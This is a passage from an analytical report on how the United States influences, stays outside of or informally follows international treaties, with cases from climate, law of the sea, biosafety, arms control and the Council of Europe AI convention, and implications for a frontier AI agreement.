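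Partners could protect themselves by making the softer wording lapse if the United States has not ratified by a certain date, or by delaying the treaty's entry into force until it has. The second option would let the Senate block the whole treaty.

The example is too pessimistic in assuming that an American signature is worth nothing by itself. If the partner valued the signature at 15, say because it would encourage other governments to sign, giving up 40 at signature with a 0.3 chance of ratification would leave the partner 5 better off on average.

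### Kyoto, 1997

On 25 July 1997, less than five months before governments met in Kyoto to agree on limits for greenhouse gases, the US Senate passed the Byrd-Hagel resolution by 95 votes to 0. It advised the president not to sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that set new limits for developed countries unless developing countries also took on specific commitments in the same period. The resolution was not binding, but it showed every delegation what the Senate would reject.

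The Senate's main demand was that the Kyoto Protocol include new commitments for developing countries. Governments had agreed in Berlin in 1995 that it would contain none, and China and the other developing countries held to that decision. The EU wanted developed countries to cut emissions to 15 percent below the 1990 level by 2010. The Clinton administration offered only a return to the 1990 level by 2008–2012 and wanted countries to be able to meet their targets partly by paying for reductions elsewhere.

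The Kyoto Protocol set a cut of 7 percent for the United States, 8 percent for the EU and 6 percent for Japan. It included emissions trading, credits for projects abroad and a five-year averaging period, all of which the United States had wanted. The EU suspected that trading would let rich countries avoid cuts at home, but it obtained only a clause making trading "supplemental" to domestic action. The protocol set no emission limits for developing countries.

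The tied-hands argument fits poorly with what happened on the issue that mattered most to the Senate. American negotiators had very strong proof that their hands were tied, yet China and India did not change their positions. The American delegation then accepted a text that clearly failed the Senate's test. That decision is hard to reconcile with Putnam's model, in which negotiators look for a deal they can get ratified. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol in November 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

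The American target in the Kyoto Protocol never took effect, but the trading rules stayed in the text and applied to the countries that had joined when it entered into force in 2005. The concession turned out to be less of a sacrifice for the Europeans than they had expected, because the EU came to support emissions trading and opened its own carbon market in January 2005. In 1994, other governments had similarly risked making concessions to a country that might not ratify, when they revised the law of the sea's rules on seabed mining largely to meet American objections.

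The protocol also gave the other governments some protection. It could enter into force only if the developed countries that ratified it had produced at least 55 percent of all developed countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The American share was about 36 percent, so the others could go ahead without the United States, but only if Russia ratified.

### Paris, 2015

President Obama first bypassed the Senate by making a political commitment. Under the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, the United States announced that it intended to cut its emissions by 17 percent by 2020. Harrington notes that the executive branch told the UN in a letter that the United States "associates itself" with the accord, instead of submitting it to the Senate.

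Many governments wanted the 2015 Paris Agreement to be binding, and the EU favoured legally binding targets. That November, US Secretary of State John Kerry said publicly that it would contain none, and President Hollande of France replied that there would be no agreement unless it was binding.

The final text gave each of them part of what he wanted. It is a treaty under international law and requires every party to prepare an emissions target, report on it and renew it every five years. But each country chooses its own target and is not legally required to reach it.

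This division suited American law. When the Senate approved the underlying climate convention in 1992, its foreign relations committee said that any later agreement on binding targets would need another Senate vote. Without such targets, Obama's lawyers could argue that he had the authority to join under the 1992 treaty, existing statutes and his own powers as president.

One word nearly upset the plan on the last day, 12 December. The American delegation noticed that the final draft of Article 4 said developed countries "shall" undertake economy-wide targets for cutting emissions, where earlier drafts had used "should". "Shall" would have created a legal obligation, which the administration thought it could not accept without the Senate's consent. The secretariat restored "should" by reading it out in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later.

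Obama joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016 without a vote in Congress. In the terms of the earlier example, the drafters had raised the chance of American consent from about 0.3 to nearly 1 by weakening the wording for every country. The United States was not the only reason for the weaker wording, because China and India did not want binding targets either. The drafters had secured only one president's consent, and his successor could withdraw, as Trump later did twice.

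### The Council of Europe convention on AI

The Council of Europe's convention, which the United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified, is the closest precedent for a binding agreement on frontier AI. Its negotiation is the hardest of the three to document because the Council keeps governments' positions confidential. The Council's secretariat refused to release the preparatory papers to a legal scholar at Lund University, so her study, Stoyanova (2025), *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces changes between the published drafts. The main sources on what each government wanted are press leaks and seven anonymous interviews that Hoxtell conducted in 2025, mostly with participants in the negotiation.

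The United States had no vote on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, but Hoxtell's interviewees described it and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, as the two dominant participants. The United States was one of eleven non-member states that helped with the drafting, according to a Council announcement reproduced in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). That paper is from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that wanted a stricter treaty.

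The Americans and the European Commission disagreed mainly about private companies. The Americans wanted the treaty to cover governments' own use of AI, and companies only where a party chose to include them. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) reported that they had pushed for this "as of day one", with British, Canadian and Israeli support. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default, with a right for governments to opt out.

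The American position was close to Schelling's textbook case. Congress had not passed a general law on AI, and President Biden's executive order applied largely to federal agencies, so his negotiators had little authority to promise rules for companies. They could accept rules for companies working on the government's behalf, because Congress had already given the executive branch that power. They told the other negotiators that the United States could not sign on any other terms.

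In January 2024 the talks reached a stalemate. The United States and several allies threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024).

The drafts had been moving towards the American position for some time. Stoyanova shows that the first versions covered AI activities "regardless of whether" public or private actors carried them out. Statewatch's *Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence* describes the first draft as limited to the public sector, which is hard to reconcile with the clause she quotes. The July 2023 draft no longer regulated companies directly and dropped several rights for individuals, including a right to have a human review a decision.

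Hoxtell's conclusion that the American opt-in model won is slightly too strong. A pure opt-in would have let governments ignore private companies altogether, but Article 3 of the convention requires every party to "address risks and impacts" from companies' activities. The Commission also secured a requirement that each party declare how it will do so.

In practice, though, the Americans got most of what they wanted. Parties need not apply the treaty's rules to companies. Under the explanatory report published with it, they can use voluntary measures instead and need not pass new legislation. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, called the separate treatment of the private sector "a significant loophole".

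The EU gave up little by making this concession, because its AI Act already regulated companies inside the EU and would continue to do so whatever the convention said. European negotiators therefore accepted looser wording in exchange for a treaty with more members and, above all, an American signature. If the loss from conceding in the earlier example were 5 instead of 40, conceding at signature would make sense even with a one-in-ten chance of American ratification. The looser wording mainly hurts people in countries that join the convention and have no AI Act of their own, and the campaign groups that wanted the treaty to protect them.

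The United States asked for a stricter treaty that would cover the use of AI for national security, partly so that governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, could not join without accepting limits on that use. The European Commission could not agree because the EU's member states regard national security as their own responsibility and had given it no mandate to negotiate on the subject. The United States still signed the final text, which exempts national security activities.

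### Market size or tied hands

The Senate may have had little to do with American influence in these negotiations. The United States has a large economy and many of the leading AI companies, so other governments want it in their treaties and will make concessions to get it. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* made this point during the AI talks. The Americans had no vote, but a treaty without their signature, or those of Canada and Japan, would have had less reach. Hoxtell also attributes some of their influence to technical expertise.

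Market size and technical lead must explain much of the American success, because domestic constraints help a government bargain only if the other governments would be hurt by its absence. Costa Rica took part in the same talks as an observer. If its legislature had refused to regulate private companies, the other governments would probably have carried on without it.

The American economy, companies and Senate do not explain why the United States won the dispute over companies and lost the one over national security, because they were the same in both. American negotiators lacked the authority to accept rules for companies, and the Commission lacked the authority to accept rules for national security. Each side prevailed on the issue where it could show that it was unable to concede.

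Another explanation fits both results. In each dispute, the drafters chose the option that left governments freer. France, Germany and several other EU states preferred a treaty with many members to a demanding one, according to Hoxtell. A government that wants looser rules can threaten to stay out, while one that wants stricter rules has to persuade the others to accept them. The pattern was much the same at Kyoto and Paris. The Americans obtained flexible rules for themselves at both conferences, but at Kyoto they could not obtain obligations for developing countries. The evidence cannot separate this explanation from the tied-hands argument, and both are probably partly right.

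A partner deciding whether to make a concession weighs what it would give up against its gain from American membership, multiplied by the chance that the United States joins. The size of the American market raises the gain, and doubts about Senate approval lower the chance. For frontier AI, the gain could be so large that partners would make concessions even for a small chance of American membership, because a treaty on training the most capable models would achieve far less without the country whose companies train many of them.

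It is hard to establish whether states that later fail to ratify obtain less in the talks. In these three cases, the United States got closest to what it wanted in Paris, the one agreement it went on to join. But governments are more likely to join agreements that suit them, so non-ratifiers would tend to have obtained less even if their negotiating partners had never discounted their promises. A fair test would measure how likely ratification looked during the talks and compare similar demands made by governments with good and bad prospects of domestic ratification.

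Case studies, such as those in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (Evans, Jacobson and Putnam, 1993), can trace how domestic politics affected a particular negotiation, but they cannot easily show what a government would have obtained with a more supportive legislature. At Kyoto and in the AI talks, other governments had good reasons to doubt that the United States would ratify. They may have given its promises less weight as a result, but they still conceded wording to it.

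## Votes, seats and interpretation once an agreement is in force

The United States helped shape the Kyoto Protocol and the Council of Europe's AI convention without becoming a party to either. But after most treaties enter into force, the parties still have to elect officials, write detailed rules and settle what vague articles mean, and a country that has not joined has no vote on any of it. The United States has had no vote under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea for most of the time since 1994, which makes the convention a good test of how much a vote matters.

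### What a party can do

Parties to the law of the sea convention automatically belong to the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. The Authority has an Assembly of all its members and a 36-member Council that negotiates the mining rules, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). The Council elects a technical commission of 41 experts.

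The parties also elect the 21 judges of a tribunal in Hamburg, and each may nominate two candidates. A commission of 21 scientists, who must be nationals of parties, reviews claims to the continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles from the coast.

Any party can propose an amendment. Under the convention's simplified procedure, which doesn't cover seabed mining, one party can defeat a proposal by objecting within twelve months. For most kinds of dispute, a party can also take another party to a court or arbitral tribunal against its wishes.

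Parties have more say over interpretation as well. Under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a court interpreting a treaty must take account of the parties' later agreements about its meaning and their shared practice in applying it. A non-party's conduct is irrelevant for that purpose.

An outsider has substitutes for most of these powers, though they are weaker.

| Power of a party | An outsider's nearest substitute |
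|---|---|
| Voting in the assembly of parties | Speaking there as an observer, or persuading a friendly party to vote its way |
| Holding seats and nominating experts or judges | Offering data and advice to the people who hold the seats |
| Proposing and blocking amendments | Persuading a party to propose or object |
| Shaping how courts read the treaty | Acting on its own view of the law, as evidence of custom |
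| Suing another party | Protesting, negotiating or supporting a party's lawsuit |

A signatory is usually in the outsider's column. Its signature may help it to get observer status, but does not give it a vote.

Market power can make these substitutes much more effective, because parties have reason to listen to a country whose companies they want to regulate or buy from. An outsider's own practice can also influence whether courts find that a custom exists. Feinman's *Lost at the South China Sea* explains that courts deciding this pay special attention to the states that a rule most affects. A treaty party's compliance is poor evidence of custom because the party may be acting only to keep the treaty. The conduct of an outsider with a large navy may therefore count for more than it would if that country joined.

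### The seat the United States turned down

According to Almond (2017), in *U.S. Accession to the Law of the Sea Convention*, the United States was one of the convention's original architects and gained more territory from it than any other country. But it objected to Part XI, the rules on seabed mining, and President Reagan refused to sign. The 1982 version of Part XI capped production and required mining companies to share technology with the International Seabed Authority's own mining arm. It did not guarantee the United States a place on the Authority's Council, and some later amendments could have bound the country without its consent.

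On 10 March 1983 Reagan announced that the United States would nevertheless follow the convention's rules on traditional uses of the sea, such as navigation. The same day he used the convention's rules to claim an exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a country controls fishing and other resources. He did not accept the mining rules and maintained that any country was free to mine the deep seabed. Congress had passed the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act in 1980 to license American miners until a treaty took over.

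Other governments reopened Part XI in the early 1990s, largely at American urging. The resulting July 1994 agreement removed the production limits and compulsory technology transfer. It also reserved a Council seat for the state that had the largest economy when the convention entered into force, which was the United States.

That seat would give the United States power to block decisions. The Council can adopt mining regulations and revenue-sharing rules only by consensus, so any one member can block them. It can take most other important decisions by a two-thirds vote, unless a majority in any of its voting groups opposes them. The American seat is in a group of four, where the United States would need two allies to stop a decision.

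President Clinton sent the convention and the 1994 agreement to the Senate that October. The United States was a provisional member of the Authority while it waited for the Senate to act, but this status expired in November 1998. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee approved the convention in 2004 and 2007, but the full Senate did not vote on it either time. After hearings in 2012, 34 senators said they would vote against it, the minimum needed to defeat it.

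Other governments still leave room for the United States. In July 2026 the Assembly elected Italy to the Council for a term starting in 2027, on the understanding that Italy would give up the seat if the United States joined.

### What the United States has lost, and what it has kept

No American can sit on the continental shelf commission, which has considered Russia's large Arctic claims without an American member. When a party sets its own shelf limits on the basis of the commission's recommendations, those limits are final and binding under the convention.

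In December 2023 the United States announced the limits of its extended continental shelf, about a million square kilometres in seven areas, without going through the commission. American officials had gathered the data to the convention's standards and argued that those standards were customary law. This approach has a respectable legal basis. Almond cites a 2012 judgment of the International Court of Justice for the principle that a state has rights over its shelf without having to claim them.

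No outside body has endorsed the US claim, and Russia has said that it does not recognise it. Rex Tillerson, then head of ExxonMobil, told the Senate in 2012 that staying out of the convention left American claims in doubt and made it harder for the United States to challenge other countries' claims. That doubt matters most to a company deciding whether to spend billions of dollars on Arctic drilling.

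Staying out has had little visible effect on the US Navy's movements. It regularly sails through waters where it thinks another country has claimed too much control. Feinman puts these operations at 29 in 2023, up from 22 the year before, although the figures seem to count claims challenged rather than voyages.

The United States has been at a greater disadvantage in court. When the Philippines brought a case against China over the South China Sea, the arbitrators refused an American request to send an observer to the hearing because they admitted only parties to the convention. Their 2016 ruling rejected China's historic claims and supported much of what the United States had argued.

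Joining the convention would not have let the United States sue China over every dispute. The two countries disagree about whether a coastal state can restrict foreign military activity in its exclusive economic zone, but China has used an option in the convention to exclude disputes over military activities from compulsory settlement. The Senate committee's draft terms for joining would have had the United States do the same.

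American companies sometimes get around the problem by finding another government to represent them. Almond reports that telecommunications companies do this when a coastal state interferes with their undersea cables. Lockheed Martin obtained exploration contracts from the Seabed Authority through a British subsidiary.

### Mining without the Authority

The Metals Company, a Canadian mining firm, has subsidiaries in Tonga and Naoero (formerly Nauru) that hold exploration contracts from the Authority. In March 2025 the company announced that an American subsidiary would instead apply to mine under the 1980 US law. On 24 April President Trump ordered agencies to speed up such permits.

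The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, had already warned that any unilateral mining would violate international law. American officials told a meeting of the Authority that the United States, as a non-party, was not bound by its mining rules. Common Dreams reported that Brazil, France and China immediately objected.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the American permits, finalised a rule in January 2026 that lets companies apply for exploration and commercial mining at the same time. The Metals Company's subsidiary applied the next day. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that the subsidiary increased its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific seabed, and that part of this area overlaps with areas the company's other subsidiaries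 hold under contracts from the Authority.

The Authority responded cautiously. In July 2025 its Council asked Carvalho to gather information from contractors that might be breaking their contracts, as Creamer Media's *Seabed regulators will scrutinise mining firms seeking US licences* reported. She wrote to 21 contractors the following January. All denied any breach, and two called the request unlawful.

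The Metals Company's two subsidiaries then took the Authority to the Hamburg tribunal, arguing that its inquiry was unfair, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). On 18 July 2026 the tribunal's seabed chamber ordered the Authority to give the subsidiaries more information about the procedure, and told both sides not to aggravate the dispute. Two days later the Council extended the Naoero subsidiary's exploration contract. Several governments insisted that the extension did not clear the company of wrongdoing, but it did not appear to penalise the company either.

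American officials attended the July meetings as observers, which let them defend the policy in person. They told the Council that NOAA had only announced that it had received applications and had not approved any, and they invited comments from other countries.

It did not give them a vote when the Assembly considered asking the tribunal for an advisory opinion. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 30 July 2026* (2026) describes the three questions in the draft. The first was whether customary law forbids countries to appropriate the deep seabed. The other two were about members' duties not to recognize claims to the seabed or rights over minerals taken from it.

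The question about minerals could matter a great deal to an American mining company. If the tribunal advised that the Authority's more than 170 members must not recognise the company's title to the metal, a smelter or carmaker in any of them would have a reason not to buy it.

China and Russia supported a request for an opinion. China also wanted to ask directly whether a non-party breaks international law by acting alone in the area. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Norway thought it was too early to decide. Their stated objections were to the rushed procedure and the wording of the questions, and some members that supported an opinion in principle also wanted more time. The four countries may therefore not have been acting to protect the United States, their ally. The Assembly asked Malta to help collect members' views before it discusses the subject again in July 2027.

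Meanwhile, the US agency NOAA has certified a separate exploration application from The Metals Company's subsidiary. Conservation groups sued over the certification on 30 September, and one plaintiff complained in the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) that NOAA had withheld the relevant documents from the public.

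The Metals Company expected a decision on its larger application by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Boursorama's *Metals Company prévoit une décision de certification pour la demande consolidée* specifies that this decision would be a certification, which comes before the permit. As of early 2026, NOAA had never issued a permit for commercial deep-seabed mining (Mondaq, *NOAA Finalizes Changes To Deep Seabed Mining Regulations*).

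So far, non-membership has left the United States free to run its own licensing system, and the Authority has not stopped it. The value of this freedom depends on whether companies can finance a mine and sell its metal while most governments consider the mining illegal. As a party with a Council seat, the United States could block the Authority's mining regulations, but it could not license mining outside the Authority.

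### The argument over joining

John Kerry, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in 2012, argued that joining the convention would secure the navigation rights on which the navy relies, strengthen the American position against Chinese claims, and give companies the legal certainty to invest. Senior military officers testified in favour. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton told the committee that every affected industry supported joining.

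The military's argument was more about the future than about any current restriction on its ships. Customary law changes as states' behaviour changes. Feinman gives the example of a code of conduct that China is negotiating with its Southeast Asian neighbours, which could shift customary law in China's favour. Parties to a treaty have a written text to rely on and a say in any amendment.

Opponents, including the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, objected to giving international bodies authority over American activities and revenue. Under Article 82 of the convention, a country must pay a share of the value of oil, gas and minerals extracted from its continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles. Payments start at 1 percent in the sixth year of production and rise to 7 percent by the twelfth. For a field producing $10 billion a year, the annual payment at the top rate would be $700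 million, which the Authority would distribute to other parties.

The Council seat would only partly address this objection, because the United States could block a plan for distributing the money but would still have to pay.

The opponents' other main argument was that the navy had managed well without the treaty. That argument has held up well for navigation, where American ships can assert a right by using it. It is much weaker for a continental shelf claim or a mining permit, because both depend on other governments and private investors accepting that the holder has good title.

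### Influence from outside: the biosafety protocol

The United States had considerable success as an outsider in negotiations on trade in genetically modified organisms. It signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1993 but never ratified it. Only parties to the convention can join its protocols, so American negotiators had no vote when governments began drafting the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety in 1996.

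The United States was not a party to the biodiversity convention, so it worked through allies. It joined Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile and Uruguay in the Miami Group, whose members exported genetically modified crops or expected to. The other five were parties to the convention and could block a consensus. In February 1999 the group rejected a compromise that almost every other government was ready to accept, and the talks in Cartagena, Colombia, broke down.

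The protocol that governments adopted in Montreal in January 2000 met the group's main commercial demand. It requires exporters of living modified organisms for planting to obtain the importing country's agreement before the first shipment, but exempts bulk shipments of grain for food, animal feed or processing, which made up most of the trade. Documents for these bulk shipments needed to state only that the grain "may contain" modified organisms.

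The Miami Group got only part of what it wanted. The protocol lets a country restrict imports even when the scientific evidence of harm is uncertain, and it contains no clear article giving trade rules priority.

In this case, the United States had influence without joining, but the conditions were favourable. It had allies that could vote and shared its commercial interest, and importers could not easily ignore the countries that grew much of their grain.

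US influence was also greatest before the text was final. The protocol left the details of grain shipment documents to a later decision. In 2006, the parties required exporters who know which modified organisms are in a shipment to state that it contains them. The United States could lobby but not vote on this requirement, and its exporters still had to deal with it when selling to countries that applied the protocol.

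### Who would set the limits for frontier AI

The Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States has signed but not ratified, gives seats in its Conference of the Parties only to parties. They will exchange information, recommend how to interpret the convention and consider amendments. The text does not give signatories a right to attend. Whether they can attend will depend on rules of procedure that the parties must adopt by consensus within a year of entry into force. The Council's cybercrime convention lets signatories attend its committee as observers, so the United States could reasonably hope for observer status under the AI convention too.

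An observer might still persuade the parties to adopt a particular interpretation, but it could not stop them from adopting a different one. Amendments need the acceptance of every party, so the United States, which has signed but not ratified the convention, could veto them only if it ratified. Ratifying would also let it veto the accession of countries that did not help to draft the convention, including China, because they can join only with the parties' unanimous consent.

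These powers matter only moderately under the current convention, because its duties are general and countries have wide discretion in applying them. A frontier AI agreement would probably include numerical thresholds. It might apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, or to those that reach a certain score on a test of dangerous skills. Whoever sets these thresholds decides which companies the agreement covers.

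The numbers would also go out of date quickly. Researchers at the institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Suppose an agreement covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. At that rate, after two years a developer could match the performance of a model at the threshold with an eighth as many operations, and the agreement would not cover the new model. Meanwhile, as companies use more computing power, models that have become ordinary would gradually cross the threshold and be covered.

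An AI agreement could not keep pace with the technology if every country had to ratify each change. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change then binds every party, including those that voted against it, without further ratification.

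If a frontier AI agreement worked this way, the United States would have to either join and be bound by votes it might lose, or stay out and have no vote. Staying out would keep the limits from legally binding the United States, but it would not protect American companies abroad. The EU's AI Act already applies to American developers that sell models in Europe, and it lets the European Commission change the computing threshold for its strictest rules. American officials can argue with the Commission about that threshold but cannot vote on it.

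The Seabed Authority is now drafting environmental limits for mining, such as how much sediment and noise a mine may produce. In July 2026 Brazil complained that there was too little scientific information to define some of these limits. Parties to an AI agreement would have a similar problem, and American companies would hold much of the information they needed. This would give the United States more influence from outside the agreement than most countries could expect, provided the companies shared what they knew and the parties trusted it.

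As a party, the United States would probably ask for a veto or for voting groups like those on the Authority's Council. A veto would let it block limits it considered too strict. But any other country with a veto could block changes to an outdated threshold, and a government whose developers had learned to build dangerous models below that threshold would have good reason to do so.

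## Following an agreement without joining it

Under Reagan's 1983 policy on navigation at sea, the United States followed an agreement it had not joined. It has done the same with two nuclear agreements, the SALT II treaty on long-range weapons and the ban on nuclear tests. Some American practice on AI already overlaps with what other governments want from an agreement, but it is much harder for them to observe.

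### How the practice works

A government first announces that it will follow certain rules, usually on the condition that others do too. It then builds the rules into its budgets, regulations or military plans. Other governments watch what it does, and some may limit themselves in return.

A country that announces it will follow an agreement without joining it normally has no legal duty to continue. The exception is when the country intends its announcement to be binding. In 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France's public promises to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere were legally binding because, in the court's view, France had intended to bind itself. American presidents avoid this result by calling their restraint a policy and attaching conditions to it.

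When officials turn the rules into plans, they also decide what the rules mean, and a rival government may read them differently. Neither government has to accept the other's reading. Outsiders have no right to inspect, so they depend on what they can learn from satellites, instruments and published documents. Even if they are satisfied and reciprocate, the next president can reverse the policy without asking the Senate or giving notice.

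### SALT II, 1979–1986

President Carter and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. Carter sent it to the Senate four days later, but in January 1980 he asked for a delay because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan. The Senate never voted on it.

The treaty limited launchers, meaning missile silos, submarine launch tubes and heavy bombers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, each side could have up to 2,400 launchers at first and 2,250 from the end of 1981. No more than 1,320 of these could be missiles with several independently aimed warheads or bombers with long-range cruise missiles. Of those 1,320, up to 1,200 could be multiple-warhead missiles, and up to 820 of these missiles could be on land.

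In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply with the SALT II treaty as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. Reagan had called the treaty fatally flawed, but in May 1982 he promised not to "undercut" it if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. This promise was looser than Carter's. An internal American note from 1986, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, described it as "not the same as abiding".

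The Soviet Union stayed just inside the limits on multiple-warhead missiles. In 1983 it had 818 of them on land, two fewer than the treaty allowed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Taunting Pandora* (1984), which argued for keeping the limits. Reagan, who wanted to drop the limits, also said in 1986 that Soviet forces had come within a few launchers of the 820 and 1,200 ceilings. The Soviet Union probably stopped at 818 because of the 820 limit. Both countries also retired older weapons to make room for new ones. For example, the United States dismantled the missile submarine *Sam Rayburn* in 1985.

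Ratification would also have brought a large cut in Soviet launchers. The Soviet Union had 2,504 when the negotiations ended and treated that number as its ceiling. Dombey (1986), in *Forgoing SALT*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office, explains that the Soviet Union never cut to the limit of 2,250 because the United States had not ratified. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks II (SALT II)* puts the required cut at roughly 270, rather than the 254 these figures imply, and notes that American forces were already below the limit.

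In other respects ratification would have added less. SALT II gave neither side the right to send inspectors, because each was to check the other with its own satellites and listening posts. Even if ratified, the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985, and the two governments kept observing its main limits after then. The treaty did not cap the total number of warheads, and Dombey estimates that each side added about 2,000 between 1982 and 1986.

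The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about what SALT II required. It allowed each side to introduce one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. The United States maintained that the Soviet SS-25 was a forbidden second type, while the Soviet government described it as an improved version of an older missile. The treaty also allowed each side to code the radio signals its missiles sent during tests unless the coding impeded verification, and the two governments disputed when Soviet coding did.

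They could discuss these complaints in a joint commission set up under earlier arms agreements, but it had no power to settle them. American officials' judgments also became firmer. The administration's early 1984 compliance report did not call the SS-25 a definite violation, but by June 1985 Reagan was calling it a clear and irreversible one.

On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would plan its forces around the Soviet threat rather than the SALT limits. He mainly blamed Soviet violations, but he also pointed out that the treaty was unratified and would have expired anyway (Reagan Library, 1986). The United States stayed within the limits until 28 November, when the Air Force deployed its 131st B-52 bomber equipped with cruise missiles.

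Reagan needed nobody's consent to deploy the bomber. The office of his national security adviser, John Poindexter, was mostly concerned with presentation. In *131st Bomber Game Plan*, Poindexter recommended a date that avoided the December meetings of NATO ministers and advised Reagan not to present the deployment as a major new decision. The Soviet government had six months' warning. If SALT II had been in force, Reagan would have had to give that much notice of withdrawal and explain which extraordinary events justified it.

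Congress then tried to use the budget to hold the president to the limits. On 6 May 1987 the House voted 245 to 181 to bar spending on weapons that exceeded them, unless he could verify that the Soviet Union had exceeded them first, according to Voteview's *100th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1987). The ban never became law, but the administration later accepted a compromise, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Key Arms Funding Issues Resolved*. It agreed to dismantle another submarine, which carried 16 missile launchers, and could convert up to 19 more bombers. The combined total of launchers and bombers would therefore rise by at most three, so the United States stayed close to limits it had publicly abandoned.

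Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev called the deployment a "major mistake" and warned that it would make new agreements harder, according to the Los Angeles Times' *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. A Soviet spokesman said there was no hurry to respond. A year later Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty abolishing their medium-range land-based missiles, so abandoning SALT II did not prevent a new agreement.

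### The nuclear test ban since 1992

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992. Congress imposed a moratorium on testing that autumn, and later presidents extended it. The 1992 law's ban was set to end if another country tested after September 1996, and India and Pakistan both did so in 1998. Since then, the moratorium has been policy rather than law.

President Clinton signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996. The Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Approval required 67. The US moratorium on nuclear testing had begun four years before Clinton signed the treaty, and it continued after the Senate's vote.

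The United States has also helped pay for detecting nuclear tests by other countries. An organisation in Vienna that is preparing for the treaty's entry into force already runs about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories to detect the seismic waves, sound and radioactive material that a nuclear explosion produces. The American share of its budget has been a little over a fifth. The network detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017.

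Since 1998 only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon. American restraint partly explains this, but the United States gave up fairly little by not testing. It had already carried out more than a thousand tests, and its laboratories can maintain existing warheads with computer models and experiments that produce no nuclear explosion.

American ratification alone could not have brought the treaty into force. All 44 countries listed in the treaty must ratify it, and nine have not, including China, India, Iran and North Korea. Until they do, nobody can demand an inspection. If the treaty were in force, inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres if 30 of the 51 members of its executive council agreed. Inspections would matter most for very small explosions, which the monitoring stations may miss.

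The treaty bans every nuclear explosion but does not define the term. The United States interprets the ban as covering any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. *#WTH A new nuclear arms race?*, a What the Hell Is Going On newsletter article sympathetic to the Trump administration, argues that the nuclear-armed states still disagree about how much yield the treaty permits.

Russia ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Putin said Russia was mirroring the United States, which had signed but not ratified. Russia remained a signatory, kept its monitoring stations running, and said it would test only if the United States did so first.

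The American position had not changed in the 23 years since Russia ratified, so it cannot explain why Putin acted when he did. The war in Ukraine had wrecked relations between the two governments, and Russia was withdrawing from other arms control arrangements. But if the United States had ratified, Putin would have needed a different justification.

The moratorium came under more serious strain on 29 October 2025, when President Trump wrote on social media that he had ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis". He cited other countries' testing programmes as the reason, but did not name the countries or say whether he meant explosive tests. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, replied in *Statement from NTI CEO Ernest J. Moniz on President Trump’s Remarks* that neither Russia nor China had carried out an explosive test since the 1990s.

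Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, told people living near the Nevada test site not to expect a mushroom cloud, according to Kyiv Post's *‘We Are Only Country Doesn’t Test’*. The Kremlin repeated Putin's warning that Russia would resume testing if others did so first, according to PBS's *Trump appears to suggest the U.S. will resume testing nuclear weapons*. On 31 October the United States cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting the nuclear testing moratorium and the test-ban treaty. The Arms Control Association says the United States had never before been alone in opposing the resolution.

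The accusations became more specific on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, gave a speech accusing China of a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) names this speech and Trump's post as the two events that made the issue urgent. China denied the accusation, and the head of the monitoring organisation said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a test. But the network is designed to detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, so it could have missed a much smaller one.

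The Hoover Institution concludes that the administration wants to conduct tests comparable to those it attributes to Russia and China. If so, the United States might interpret the treaty more loosely and claim to still be following it. It would not need any other country's agreement to do this because it is not a party to the treaty.

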